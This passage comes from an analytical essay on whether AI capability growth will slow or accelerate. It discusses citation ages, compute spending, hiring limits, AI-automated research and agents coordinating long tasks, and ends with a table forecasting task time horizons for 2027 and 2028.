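Citation ages also depend on things other than progress. In the simple growth model, the mean age falls from 4.0 years to 3.6 if authors lose interest in old papers at 10% a year instead of 7%, and by the same amount if the literature grows by 21% a year instead of 18%. Correcting for the number of papers would help separate these two causes, but it wouldn't remove the effects of longer reference lists, reviewers' demands or AI search tools.

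A more serious problem is that the most important work may never be published, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest. If companies keep their methods for speeding up progress secret, academics can't cite them. References could then get older while progress accelerates, because outsiders would have fewer new results to build on.

Citation ages may still be useful in a subfield with no good benchmark, where a sharp fall in references to one family of methods would at least show that researchers had moved on from it. But a forecaster would first have to check whether such falls came before measured improvements in the past. For frontier models, training budgets and repeated tests on fixed tasks are much better indicators.

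### Will the trend bend?

The simplest argument for a slowdown is that companies will run out of money for larger training runs. The estimates from Genewein and colleagues imply that spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would be followed by one costing about $98 billion five years later and about $1.5 trillion after eight years.

If spending stopped growing, computing would still get cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year and methods might still improve by a factor of 3, so effective compute would grow by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year instead of 11.25. If the time horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by a given factor, progress would run at about log 4.5/log 11.25, or 62%, of its old pace. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.8 months. The slowdown would be worse if better methods depend on scale, as the transformer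 did, and milder if companies found cheaper ways to improve models, which is roughly what happened with reinforcement learning.

A company can expand a new kind of training, such as reinforcement learning, much faster than its total budget while that training uses only a small part of the budget. If the share starts at 1% and doubles every three months, it will reach 100% in about 20 months. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as total spending. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. Through November 2026, there was little sign of a slowdown on either the capability index or METR's measure.

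Ideas may also get harder to find. Tadepalli points out that some of the easiest gains could be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Companies have kept up the pace partly by hiring, and OpenAI's staff has multiplied by about 2.3 each year. At that rate, a company of 1,000 people would have about 64,000 five years later, so hiring can't make up for harder-to-find ideas for long.

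AI could supply the extra labour instead, though in Tadepalli's central estimate its efficiency improves barely fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Progress kept accelerating in about half of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability, because the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development.

Slow adoption is a different kind of limit, because it doesn't stop the next model from scoring higher. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. It adds that changes in what people do at work are barely visible in labour-market data. Forecasts of wages or employment therefore shouldn't use a benchmark's doubling time. If customers were slow enough to pay for AI, companies would also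 eventually have less to spend on training.

The main argument that progress will speed up is that AI does a growing share of AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Davidson, drawing on the same assessment, now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

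Davidson's reason is that a self-sustaining acceleration has three requirements. Better models must supply much more research labour, the extra labour must produce more research even when compute for experiments is scarce, and that research must produce better models. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first requirement but barely changed his view of the second.

Time horizons could also rise sharply for a reason that has little to do with AI research. Cotra observes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long, because most big software projects are collections of smaller jobs that a team can divide up. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and finish projects of almost any length, so the measured horizon would rise without limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might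 take a person two months.

A year of new data may not show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026. Its slow case uses the 5.8-month doubling time from the spending calculation, and in its fast case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Case | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute stops growing | 110 hours | 480 hours |
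| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After one year, the forecasts for steady and accelerating progress differ by a factor of 1.4, well within the 2.3-fold error that a mistake in the human times could cause. After two years they differ by a factor of 14, but testing a forecast of 37,000 hours would require tasks that take a person about 18 years of full-time work, and nobody has a set of tasks that long.
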